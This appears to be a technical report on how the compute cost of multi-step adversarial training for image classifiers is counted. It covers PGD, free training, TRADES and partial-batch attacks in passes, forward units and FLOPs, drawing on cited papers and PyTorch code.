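# The compute cost of multi-step adversarial training and how it is counted

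## What multi-step adversarial training computes and how its cost is measured

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier robust, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not change its label. Standard training uses the pictures as they are. In adversarial training, a program first searches for a small change to each picture that raises the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered version. The multi-step form refines that change over K steps before every update of the classifier, so it is usually estimated to take about K + 1 times as much compute as standard training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) say this heavy use of compute has slowed research on robustness because it makes large networks hard to train and new ideas slow to try.

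*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". It showed that a perturbation hardly visible to a person could make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly, and that the same perturbation often fooled a second network trained on different data. Random noise does much less harm. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while much smaller adversarial perturbations fooled the networks they targeted every time. Adding random noise to the training pictures would take almost no computation, but because it is so much less harmful, a training program has to use additional computation to search for adversarial perturbations.

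The change to an image is usually kept small by limiting how far any single colour value may move. This limit is written ε (epsilon). Digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 of the full range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

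Researchers chose these limits so that the correct label should survive any allowed change, but this is only roughly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate from a small test with human viewers that about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fits its label, so even a classifier as good as a person would not get a perfect score.

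### The attack inside the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the source that both come from. θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. δ is the perturbation, and ‖δ‖∞ is its largest change to any one colour value. L is the loss, which grows as the network's prediction gets worse. The inner part (max) is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part (min) is the training, which looks for the weights that keep the average loss low under that attack.

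Nobody computes the inner maximum exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks as δ varies. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins from a random perturbation within the limit and then repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t},\,y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ shows, for each colour value in the picture, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The update uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The gradient's size matters little here because the limit applies to each value separately. The projection Π then brings any value that has gone past the limit back within it. Wong and colleagues write this projection as a clip to the interval from −ε to ε.

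For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each and limited the change in each colour value to 8 levels, on a scale of 0 to 255. Suppose the random start raises one colour value by 5 levels and the gradient for that value is positive. The first step increases the change to 7 levels. The second increases it to 9, and the projection reduces it to 8, where it stays unless the gradient becomes negative.

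Each such update is one attack step, and PGD-K training is adversarial training with K attack steps per batch of images. Ten steps have since become common on CIFAR-10, and both Bartoldson and colleagues and the baselines in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) use ten. Single-step training, with K = 1, goes back to the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed as a faster replacement for the optimiser used in the earliest attacks.

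Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the loss rose quickly, then levelled off at similar values even when the runs reached different local maxima, so steps beyond the first handful would have gained little. The number of steps, K, is still a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, point out that PGD can stall early if the step size is badly chosen, and further steps then add computation without making the attack stronger.

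After the last attack step, the training program updates the weights once, using the attacked pictures as ordinary training data. It does not trace the effect of the weights back through all K steps, which would take much more compute. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the ordinary gradient at the true inner maximum already points the right way for the outer problem. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because their networks are not smooth and their attacks find only approximate maxima. Their evidence for the shortcut is that the adversarial loss kept falling during training.

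### Forward and backward passes

The attack and the weight update both need gradients, and both compute them by backpropagation. A network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) divides backpropagation into two passes. The forward pass runs the picture through the layers from first to last and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, using those stored values to compute how the loss depends on what came earlier.

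In the backward pass, each layer computes two gradients, which *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) calls the weight gradient and the input gradient. The weight gradient measures how the loss would respond to a change in that layer's weights, and training uses it to adjust them. The input gradient measures how the loss would respond to a change in the layer's input, and it is used to continue the calculation in the preceding layer. The first layer's input is the image. Standard training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the image, but PGD does, because it is the ∇ in the update above.

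Networks process images in groups called batches and normally update their weights once per batch. An epoch is one trip through the whole training set. With batches of 100, an epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contains 500 weight updates. Here, a pass means one forward pass plus one backward pass for one batch. Standard training needs one pass per batch.

Each attack step also needs a forward and a backward pass, and it starts from the perturbation that the previous step produced. The K steps must therefore run in sequence, even if the images in a batch are split across more processors.

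### Units of cost

Papers report training compute in several units that do not convert cleanly into one another. The simplest is the epoch, one pass through the data, which leaves out the work done on each batch, including the entire attack. Epoch counts are also not comparable across data sets of different sizes. Bartoldson and colleagues, who train on millions of computer-generated images, therefore convert to ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs, counting 5 million images seen once each as 100 epochs.

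A count of passes includes the computation added by the attack and does not depend on the machine, but it ignores the size of the network and treats every pass as the same amount of computation. *SORA* (2026) includes a table of pass counts, which lists 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch for PGD-10 training. Multiplying these by the number of epochs gives the passes per image, so 30 epochs of PGD-10 training take 330 forward and 330 backward passes per image, compared with 30 of each for standard training of the same length.

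The number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) measures the amount of arithmetic, including the effect of network size, but not how efficiently a real processor can carry it out. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, multiplies the operations in a forward and a backward pass on one example by the number of examples and the number of epochs to get the total. For PGD-K training, the calculation must also include the attack's passes.

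In this report, FLOPs means a number of floating-point operations, though some authors use FLOPS to mean operations per second. Because processors often do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, some counting tools count the pair as one operation and others count it as two. Two papers can therefore report FLOP counts that differ by a factor of two for identical training runs.

Wall-clock time, the elapsed time of a run, includes everything that slows training down, from loading images to waiting for memory, but it also depends on the machine and the code. If these differ between runs, they may affect the measured time as much as the training method does. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), for example, compares methods in seconds per epoch under identical conditions.

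GPU-hours are the elapsed hours multiplied by the number of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most of this training runs. They measure how much hardware a run occupied, but not which hardware. Four GPUs running for five days make 480 GPU-hours whatever the GPU model, although a current GPU does many times the work of a ten-year-old one in the same time. *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) notes another ambiguity, which is that some authors count all the time a job occupied a processor, while others count only the time the processor was computing.

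To convert GPU-hours into FLOPs, one multiplies the processor time by the chip's peak speed and by its estimated utilisation, the share of that peak which the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through a case of 2,500 days on V100 chips, an Nvidia model with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, and gets 8.1 × 10²¹ operations with an assumed utilisation of 30%. But the group's own experiments on image networks with single GPUs gave utilisations anywhere from 30% to 75%, so such an estimate can easily be off by a factor of two.

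*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that different units of compute cost can rank the same models in opposite orders, and that authors who report only the unit that favours their model may mislead readers unintentionally. Its examples concern network designs, but the warning also applies to adversarial training, because methods for reducing its compute often change several things at once: the number of passes, the work in each pass and the number of epochs.

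### Robust accuracy, and what counts as cheaper

The compute used for adversarial training is hard to interpret without knowing how robust the resulting classifier is. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may cause errors on images that the classifier labeled correctly under a weaker one. Researchers therefore have to report robust accuracy with the attack and the ε they used.

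AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a common minimum test, consists of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein tested 49 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Much of the apparent progress had come from weak testing. Croce and colleagues adopted AutoAttack for RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

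Measuring the compute cost of adversarial training means finding out how much more compute a robust model requires than an ordinary one, and how to tell whether one method of training it requires less compute than another. The first comparison uses a cost ratio, which is the compute cost of the adversarial run, or of one epoch of it, divided by that of the matching standard run or epoch. The ratio depends heavily on which standard run is chosen as the match. One possible baseline is a standard run of the same length on the same network, and another is the quickest known way to train an ordinary classifier.

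Research on ordinary training suggests a way to measure this cost. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long each training method takes to reach a set result on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses a competition that gave every task a target score and a time budget. For robust classifiers, the equivalent measure would be the time to reach a given AutoAttack accuracy at a given ε, probably with a minimum accuracy on unaltered images, since robust training tends to lower that accuracy.

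Dehghani and colleagues observe that even if a fair comparison shows one method reaching a target quality in half the time, that method may be slower to reach a slightly higher target, or may never reach it. They also reject the popular claim that a new method does almost as well as an old one with a fraction of the compute, because the old method may never have been tuned for efficiency and might win if it were. Such retuning takes many trial runs, and *Green AI* (2019) proposes that researchers report the computation in all of those runs along with the final one.

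## Counting passes: where the factor K+1 comes from

The factor K + 1 comes from counting the passes behind a single weight update. In the pseudocode that Wong and colleagues give for PGD training, the program does three things with each batch:

1. It sets the starting perturbation, which needs no pass.
2. It takes K attack steps, which need one pass each. The clipping after each step does not involve the network and adds none.
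3. It updates the weights on the attacked images, which needs one more pass.

The weight gradient needs its own pass because the last attack pass runs the network on δ^(K−1), the perturbation before the final step. The program computes δ^K only after that pass, so training on δ^K requires another one. A program that instead took the weight gradient from the last attack pass would be doing PGD-(K−1) training, which takes K passes by the same rule.

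For a whole run with E epochs, N training images and batches of B images, the total is

$$\text{passes} = E\times\frac{N}{B}\times(K+1)$$

with N/B rounded up to a whole number. Wong and colleagues list 205 epochs for the seven-step CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues. Suppose the batches hold 128 images, the size that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, use. The 50,000 training images then make 391 batches, the last of them only partly full. Over 205 epochs that comes to 80,155 weight updates and 641,240 passes, and the attack accounts for 561,085 of those passes. A standard run of the same length needs 80,155.

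Larger batches mean fewer passes but more work per pass, so runs with different batch sizes are easier to compare in passes per image, E × (K + 1). With E = 205 and K = 7, that is 205 × 8 = 1,640, compared with 205 for standard training. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) similarly breaks run time down into passes, data points and epochs, and treats each as a factor that can be reduced separately.

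### K times or K + 1 times

Papers differ on whether adversarial training with K attack steps takes K or K + 1 times as much computation as standard training. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, estimate adversarial training time by multiplying the standard training time by the number of attack steps. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, say their 30-step training takes about 30 times as much computation as standard training, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* still gives the factor as roughly K. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use K + 1, which gives a factor of 11 for Kannan and colleagues' ten-step training and 31 for Xie and colleagues' training.

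The shorter rule, a factor of K, leaves out the weight update, which hardly matters when the attack has many steps. At K = 30 it gives 30 instead of 31, an error of about 3%, but at K = 7 the error is 12.5%. At K = 1 it gives 1 instead of 2, which implies that single-step training takes no more compute than standard training. Wong and colleagues state the general rule as a factor of K, yet they equate one epoch of single-step training with two standard epochs, which fits K + 1 but not K.

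The factor K + 1 assumes that the weight update uses only one version of each image. Xie and colleagues update on attacked images alone, so 31 is right for their run. Kannan and colleagues add the loss on the clean images to the loss on the attacked ones. If each image appears in both forms, the update takes two passes, and their ten-step training takes 12 times the standard compute per batch, rather than the 11 times that Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives.

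Mucsányi and colleagues give K + 1 as the factor for one batch and "at least" K + 1 for a whole run, because the harder problem may take more epochs to learn. They add that the relative cost would be higher still if robustness also required a larger network. With E_adv epochs of adversarial training and E_std epochs of standard training on the same network, the cost ratio in passes is

$$(K+1)\times\frac{E_{\text{adv}}}{E_{\text{std}}}$$

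At K = 7, an adversarial run with 1.5 times as many epochs as the standard run therefore has a ratio of 8 × 1.5 = 12. The ratio can fall below K + 1 if the adversarial run needs fewer epochs than the standard run. Saying that the ratio is "at least" K + 1 assumes that this does not happen, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### How other methods change the count

The table gives the number of passes each time a batch comes up in training. The last column assumes ten attack steps, eight repeats, two random starts and attacks on a quarter of the images, where these apply.

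| Method | Passes per batch | Weight updates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-step training | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-K training | K + 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Free training, m repeats | m | m | 8 |
| TRADES, K steps | K + 2, plus at least 1 forward pass | 1 | 12, plus 1 forward pass |
| PGD-K from R random starts | RK + 1, plus R forward passes | 1 | 21, plus 2 forward passes |
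| PGD-K on a fraction r of images | rK + 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

Refinements of single-step training are often designed to stay at two passes. *SORA*, for example, adapts the size of the attack step during training. This requires a second gradient with respect to the image, which it gets by extending the backward pass of the weight update to the input.

Free training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, computes the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation in one backward pass, then updates both. Each pass allows only one attack step, so the program repeats each batch m times in a row, and the perturbation builds up over the repeats. The next batch starts from the perturbation left by the previous one. PGD training keeps the weights fixed during the attack, but free training changes them after every step, so each new perturbation was computed for slightly older weights.

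Repeating every batch m times would multiply the compute by m, so Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, a nominal 205 epochs becomes about 26 trips through the data with eight passes per image on each trip, or about 205 passes per image in all. This is the same as standard training and an eighth of the 1,640 passes for PGD-7. The convention can make epoch counts misleading. For example, Wong and colleagues list a free-training run on ImageNet as 92 epochs, although with m = 4 it goes through the data only 23 times.

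The saving disappears if the number of epochs stays the same. Wang and colleagues do not divide the number of epochs by m, so in their ten-epoch comparison PGD-7 training and free training with eight repeats both take 80 passes per image. Free training makes eight weight updates per batch, while PGD-7 makes one. Free training therefore saves compute only if the extra updates let the network learn in fewer epochs.

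Shafahi and colleagues tried repeating batches in standard training, with no attack, and found that a few repeats did little harm but that many reduced accuracy drastically. Wang and colleagues saw uneven progress with eight repeats, which they attribute to the network losing what it had learned from other batches. They instead start with one repeat and add more during training. In the version that adds one every three epochs, ten epochs take 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 4 = 22 passes per image, slightly more than the 20 of single-step training.

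TRADES is an adversarial training loss that compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The attack searches for a perturbation that drives the two outputs apart, so it needs the clean output as a reference. Because the weights stay fixed during the attack, one forward pass on the clean images can serve all K steps, but a program that recomputes the reference at each step needs K forward passes. The weight update then uses both versions of each image. Bartoldson and colleagues count this as twice the arithmetic of an ordinary update, or two passes.

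With random restarts, the program runs the whole attack from several starting points and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss. This multiplies the attack's compute by the number of starts and adds a forward pass at the end of each attack to measure the final loss.

### Attacking only part of each batch

Some methods attack only the images that seem most useful for robustness and train on the rest as they are. Let r be the fraction attacked. Each attack step then processes rB images instead of B, which is r of a full pass, and K steps cost rK. The weight update still covers the whole batch and costs one pass. Relative to full PGD-K training, the cost is

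$$\frac{rK+1}{K+1}$$

The speed-up is the inverse, (K + 1)/(rK + 1). For any r below 1, this is less than 1/r, because 1/r equals (K + 1)/(rK + r), which has a smaller denominator. If the program attacks a quarter of the images, the speed-up is therefore always below 4. It is 1.6 at K = 1, 3.1 at K = 10 and 3.6 at K = 30. The maximum speed-up for a given K is K + 1, which the program reaches when it attacks no images and is doing standard training.

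Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each batch with ten steps. They say this cuts the computation for PGD training by a factor of about 1/r, where r is the fraction attacked, which would be four here. They report a roughly threefold saving on MNIST, close to that prediction. A stricter count gives 2.9, because their loss covers both the full clean batch and the attacked quarter, so the update takes 1.25 passes. On CIFAR-10, their training time fell only from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes. This is a speed-up of 1.29, far short of either count, though they call it nearly a twofold reduction.

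Choosing the images also takes computation, which the formula leaves out. One of the two selection rules that Ye and colleagues test compares the weight gradient of each image with the batch average, which takes at least one more pass on the clean images. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) ranks images by how much the network's output changes when the input changes slightly, which takes extra forward passes. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) runs a simple attack on the whole training set to find the vulnerable images, and reports training that is 2 to 3.5 times faster. With ten-step attacks, the formula gives speed-ups in that range when the program attacks about 21% to 45% of the images, not counting the computation needed to find them.

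*Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* removes images from the training set. This saves more per image than skipping only the attack, because it also removes the weight update. Keeping a quarter of the data cuts the passes by a factor of four if the number of epochs stays the same, but the network then learns nothing from the other three quarters.

### Why more processors do not shorten the attack

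The attack steps on a batch have to run in sequence. The weight update depends on the final perturbation, and the next batch depends on the new weights, so all 641,240 passes in the CIFAR-10 example form a single chain. If each pass took ten milliseconds, the run would last about 107 minutes, compared with 13 for standard training. Adding GPUs would shorten it only by making the individual passes faster.

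GPUs can divide the images in a batch and process them in parallel. Xie and colleagues split batches of 4,096 images among 128 GPUs, so that each handled 32, but every GPU still had to run 30 attack steps in sequence before each update. Random restarts, unlike attack steps, do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training* that single-step adversarial training needs two gradient computations in sequence, so it takes at least twice as long as standard training even with unlimited processors. By the same reasoning, PGD-K training takes at least K + 1 times as long for the same number of updates, if all passes take equal time.

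Larger batches reduce the number of updates, and hence the length of the chain, but accuracy falls if they are too large. When Liu and colleagues trained a standard ImageNet network, its accuracy fell from 76.9% with batches of about a thousand images to 73.2% with 128,000 and 64.7% with 256,000. Standard training can also use larger batches, so they do not remove the gap between standard and adversarial training.

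They prepare the attacks with slightly outdated weights. While one group of processors updates the weights on the current batch, another prepares the attacked images for the next batch using the weights from before that update. The number of passes stays the same, but the two computations overlap, and with enough processors each update takes about as long as in standard training. Liu and colleagues used a single attack step and aimed for accuracy on ordinary images, not robustness. Overlapping a K-step attack in the same way would require starting it K updates early, when the weights might differ much more from the weights at the time of training. Their experiments do not show how well that would work.

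### Treating every pass as equal

All these totals are based on the assumption that every pass takes the same amount of compute. Shafahi and colleagues justify this by noting that the gradient for the perturbation takes about as much compute as the gradient for the weights. The match is only approximate, because an attack step doesn't use the weight gradients, so a program can skip computing them.

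## Counting arithmetic: why an attack step can cost less than a training step

Skipping the weight gradients roughly halves the arithmetic in an attack step's backward pass. This reduces the total arithmetic of PGD-10 training from 11 times that of standard training to about 7.7 times.

### The two halves of the backward pass

The measure here is the forward unit, the arithmetic of one forward pass on one batch. Consider a layer that multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to give an output Y. X has n columns and one row for each of the B images, and W has n rows and m columns. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, training the layer involves three matrix products:

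$$Y = XW,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = G\,W^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}G$$

The first product is the forward pass, the second gives the input gradient, and the third the weight gradient. Each takes B × n × m multiplications and about as many additions, so each totals one forward unit over the whole network.

The same split applies to convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image and account for most of the computation in these classifiers. The comments in *flop_counter.py*, the operation counter in the PyTorch training framework, give a small example. Three input values A, B and C and a filter with weights i and j produce the outputs Ai + Bj and Bi + Cj, which take four multiplications to compute. If D and E are the gradients of the loss with respect to those outputs, the input gradients are Di, Dj + Ei and Ej, and the weight gradients are AD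 + BE and BD + CE. Each set of gradients also takes four multiplications.

A standard training step therefore takes 3 units of compute, one each for the forward pass, the input gradients and the weight gradients. An attack step without weight gradients takes 2. Research on language models uses the same proportions. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) counts 2 operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to attacks on language models, counting 6 operations per weight and token for a training pass but only 4 for an attack step.

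Standard training takes slightly less than 3 units because it does not need the first layer's input gradient, which is the gradient with respect to the image. The difference is negligible because the first layer is so small. In WideResNet-28-10, a common network for CIFAR-10, it accounts for about 0.9 million of the 10.5 billion operations in a forward pass, or less than 0.01%. Free training can therefore get its image gradient with almost no extra computation, since the weight update has already carried the gradient back to the first layer.

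### The cost ratio in forward units

PGD-K training takes K attack steps of 2 units each and one weight update of 3 units. Dividing by the 3 units of a standard step gives the cost ratio for runs with the same number of epochs:

$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

| Attack steps K | Ratio in passes, K + 1 | Forward units, 2K + 3 | Ratio in arithmetic, (2K + 3)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2.33 |
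| 7 | 8 | 17 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 23 | 7.67 |
| 20 | 21 | 43 | 14.3 |
| 30 | 31 | 63 | 21 |

The two ratios differ by K/3 because each attack step takes two units of arithmetic instead of three. The arithmetic is 17% lower than the pass count implies with one attack step and 30% lower with ten, and the saving never exceeds a third, however many steps are used.

Methods that use fewer attack steps therefore save less compute than a pass count suggests. Free training computes the weight gradients in every pass, so each pass takes 3 units. With eight repeats, it makes as many passes per batch as PGD-7 training but takes 24 units, while PGD-7 takes 17 if its attack skips the weight gradients. When free training divides its epochs by eight, as Shafahi and colleagues intended, PGD-7 takes 5.67 times as much compute rather than 8 times.

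The same applies to attacking only part of each batch. Attacking a fraction r of the images reduces the compute from 2K + 3 to 2rK + 3 units. With a quarter of the images and ten steps, the compute falls from 23 units to 8, a speed-up of 2.9, whereas counting passes gives a speed-up of 3.1.

How much less arithmetic an attack step takes than a training step also depends on what the standard run computes. He and colleagues include a method that keeps the network's original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones. The weight gradients then take almost no arithmetic, so a training pass takes about 2 units, the same as an attack step. Adversarial training of the added weights therefore again takes K + 1 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training of the same weights.

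### Code that computes gradients it does not use

An attack step takes 2 units only if the program skips the weight gradients. PyTorch's most familiar command, `loss.backward()`, computes a gradient for every tensor marked as needing one. During training this includes all the weights, so the attack step takes 3 units and the cost ratio returns to K + 1. The alternative, `torch.autograd.grad`, computes gradients only for the tensors the program specifies. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Custom loss function with a gradient operation*, a user writing single-step adversarial training asks about this difference because `backward` would store gradients on all the tensors as a side effect.

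Both forms occur in real code. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in the code for *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, use `backward` for the attack. Their script for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, reads the gradient for the perturbation and clears only that one between steps. The weight gradients from all ten steps accumulate until the program discards them just before the weight update. With the script's default settings, each batch takes:

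- 30 units for ten attack steps with weight gradients
- 1 unit for a forward pass that measures the final loss, which is useful for comparing random restarts but redundant with the default single start
- 3 units for the weight update
- 1 unit for a forward pass on the clean images, which only supplies figures for the training log

The total is 35 units, about 50% more than the 23 in the table. That is 11.7 times a plain standard step, which takes 3 units. The script's own standard mode takes 4 units because it also runs the extra forward pass for the log, so the ratio within the script is 8.75. With mixup, an option that blends pairs of training images, each attack step runs the forward pass twice and takes 4 units.

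Two people can therefore run PGD-10 with the same settings and differ by 50% in the amount of arithmetic they do. This difference doesn't affect the accuracy of the trained network, and the code was written to study overfitting, not to save compute.

The leaner form appears in torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks. Its version of the TRADES attack computes the clean output once, then at each step takes the gradient with respect to only the attacked images. A TRADES training script quoted in another forum thread, *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, also takes the gradient with respect to only the perturbation. PyTorch's counter can be used to check such code because it counts each convolution's input gradient and weight gradient separately, and only when the backward pass computes them. The count for a lean attack step should be about twice that of the forward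 pass.

### The 27 units of a TRADES update

Bartoldson and colleagues ran PyTorch's counter on their own training loop, which uses TRADES with ten attack steps. One update took 27 times the operations of a forward pass. Since a standard update takes about 3, they put adversarial training at nine times the cost of standard training per update. The 27 units consist of:

- 20 for the attack: ten steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass that computes only input gradients
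- 1 for a forward pass on the clean images, whose output the attack uses as its reference
- 2 for the forward passes in the TRADES loss, one on the clean images and one on the attacked images
- 4 for the backward pass of the weight update, which is twice the usual 2 because it covers both versions of each image

The clean images go through the network twice with the same weights, once for the attack and once for the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that a program could reuse the first output and save a forward pass. That would bring the total to 26 units and the ratio to 8.7. But the program would have to keep the clean pass's intermediate values in memory throughout the attack, because the backward pass for the weight update uses them.

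With K attack steps, a TRADES update takes 2K + 7 units, compared with 2K + 3 for PGD-K training. The extra 4 units matter most when the attack is short. TRADES takes 1.8 times as much arithmetic as PGD training at one step, but only 1.17 times as much at ten. The factor of nine is therefore specific to ten-step TRADES with an attack that skips weight gradients. If the attack also computed them, the update would take 37 units, or 12.3 times as much arithmetic as a standard update.

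### Counting every backward pass as two forward passes

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, used the DeepSpeed Flops Profiler to estimate the compute for 320 adversarially trained models. The profiler could not measure backward passes, so they assumed that each one takes twice as many operations as a forward pass, as is usual for standard training. Each attack step therefore counts as three forward passes, whether or not the code computes the weight gradients.

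The table compares the two conventions, in forward units per batch. The numbers in brackets are cost ratios to standard training.

| Training method | Attack step = 2 units | Attack step = 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3 (1) | 3 (1) |
| PGD-7 | 17 (5.67) | 24 (8) |
| Free training, 8 repeats | 24 (8) | 24 (8) |
| PGD-10 | 23 (7.67) | 33 (11) |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 27 (9) | 37 (12.3) |

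For ten-step TRADES, the second convention gives a total 37% higher than the first. Training WideResNet-28-10 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, at 10.5 billion operations per forward pass on one image, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations by the first convention and 1.9 × 10¹⁸ by the second. A reader comparing papers that use different conventions could mistake this difference for a gain in efficiency.

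Within a single study, the convention matters less if every run uses the same number of attack steps, because every estimate is then off by the same percentage. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the number from one to ten. Their estimates for PGD training are right if their code computed the weight gradients during the attack. If it skipped them, the estimates are 20% too high at one step and 43% too high at ten, which overstates the compute used by long attacks relative to short ones.

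They also compare TRADES with PGD training. On WideResNet-28-10, they report that TRADES multiplies the operations per epoch by 1.3 with one attack step and by 1.08 with ten, and they attribute the difference to one additional forward pass. Under their counting convention, however, one additional forward pass would give factors of 7/6 = 1.17 and 34/33 = 1.03. Also counting the clean images in the weight update, as Bartoldson and colleagues do, would give 1.67 and 1.12. Two additional forward passes would give 1.33 and 1.06, the closest to the reported figures, so the estimate may leave out the larger backward pass of the TRADES update.

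Counting conventions can vary even within one paper. *ScAn-Bench* counts forward and backward passes for its language models, but for its models of images and text it multiplies the operations in a forward pass by the number of training samples and leaves out the backward pass. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) counts 3 units for each forward pass followed by a backward pass in training, and lists the arithmetic of passes without gradients as a separate term. Adversarial training needs one more category, for passes that compute only input gradients.

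### Conventions in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use different conventions. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) multiply the operations for classifying one image by the number of images seen in training and by 27, the number of units from Bartoldson and colleagues. This suits their experiments, which also use TRADES, and the 27 cancels when they compare two such runs. But their introduction gives nine as the factor for adversarial training in general. For PGD-10 training, that is too high if the code skips unused weight gradients and too low if it computes them.

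He et al. count 2 units for an attack step on the input and less for one on a hidden layer, because the backward pass can stop at that layer. The image attacks in this report need the gradient to reach the first layer, so they can't use this shortcut.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that adversarial fine-tuning with one attack step takes about 1.66 times the operations of ordinary fine-tuning. This matches (2K + 3)/3 at K = 1, but the 5 units are counted differently: one forward pass for the attack (1 unit), two forward passes for training on the clean and attacked inputs together (2 units), and a single backward pass (2 units). A backward pass over both versions would normally take 4 units, which would raise the ratio to 2.33. If the attack uses gradients, it also needs its own backward pass, which adds 1 unit and raises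 the ratio to 2.67.

Other papers avoid the issue by not counting operations. *SORA* tabulates pass counts and ignores differences in the computational graph, such as whether a pass computes weight gradients. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* models the time per epoch as a fixed amount for standard training plus an amount for each input-gradient computation, so it need not assume that the two are equal.

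### What a FLOP count leaves out

Even a correct count covers only part of the work. PyTorch's counter includes matrix products, convolutions and attention (which relates tokens to one another in language models). It leaves out the additions for bias terms and has no formulas for normalisation layers or activation functions. These layers and functions need little arithmetic, but the processor still has to read and write every value they handle, which can take longer than the calculation. An attack step has to pass through the same layers as a weight update, so skipping a third of the counted operations may not save a third of the time.

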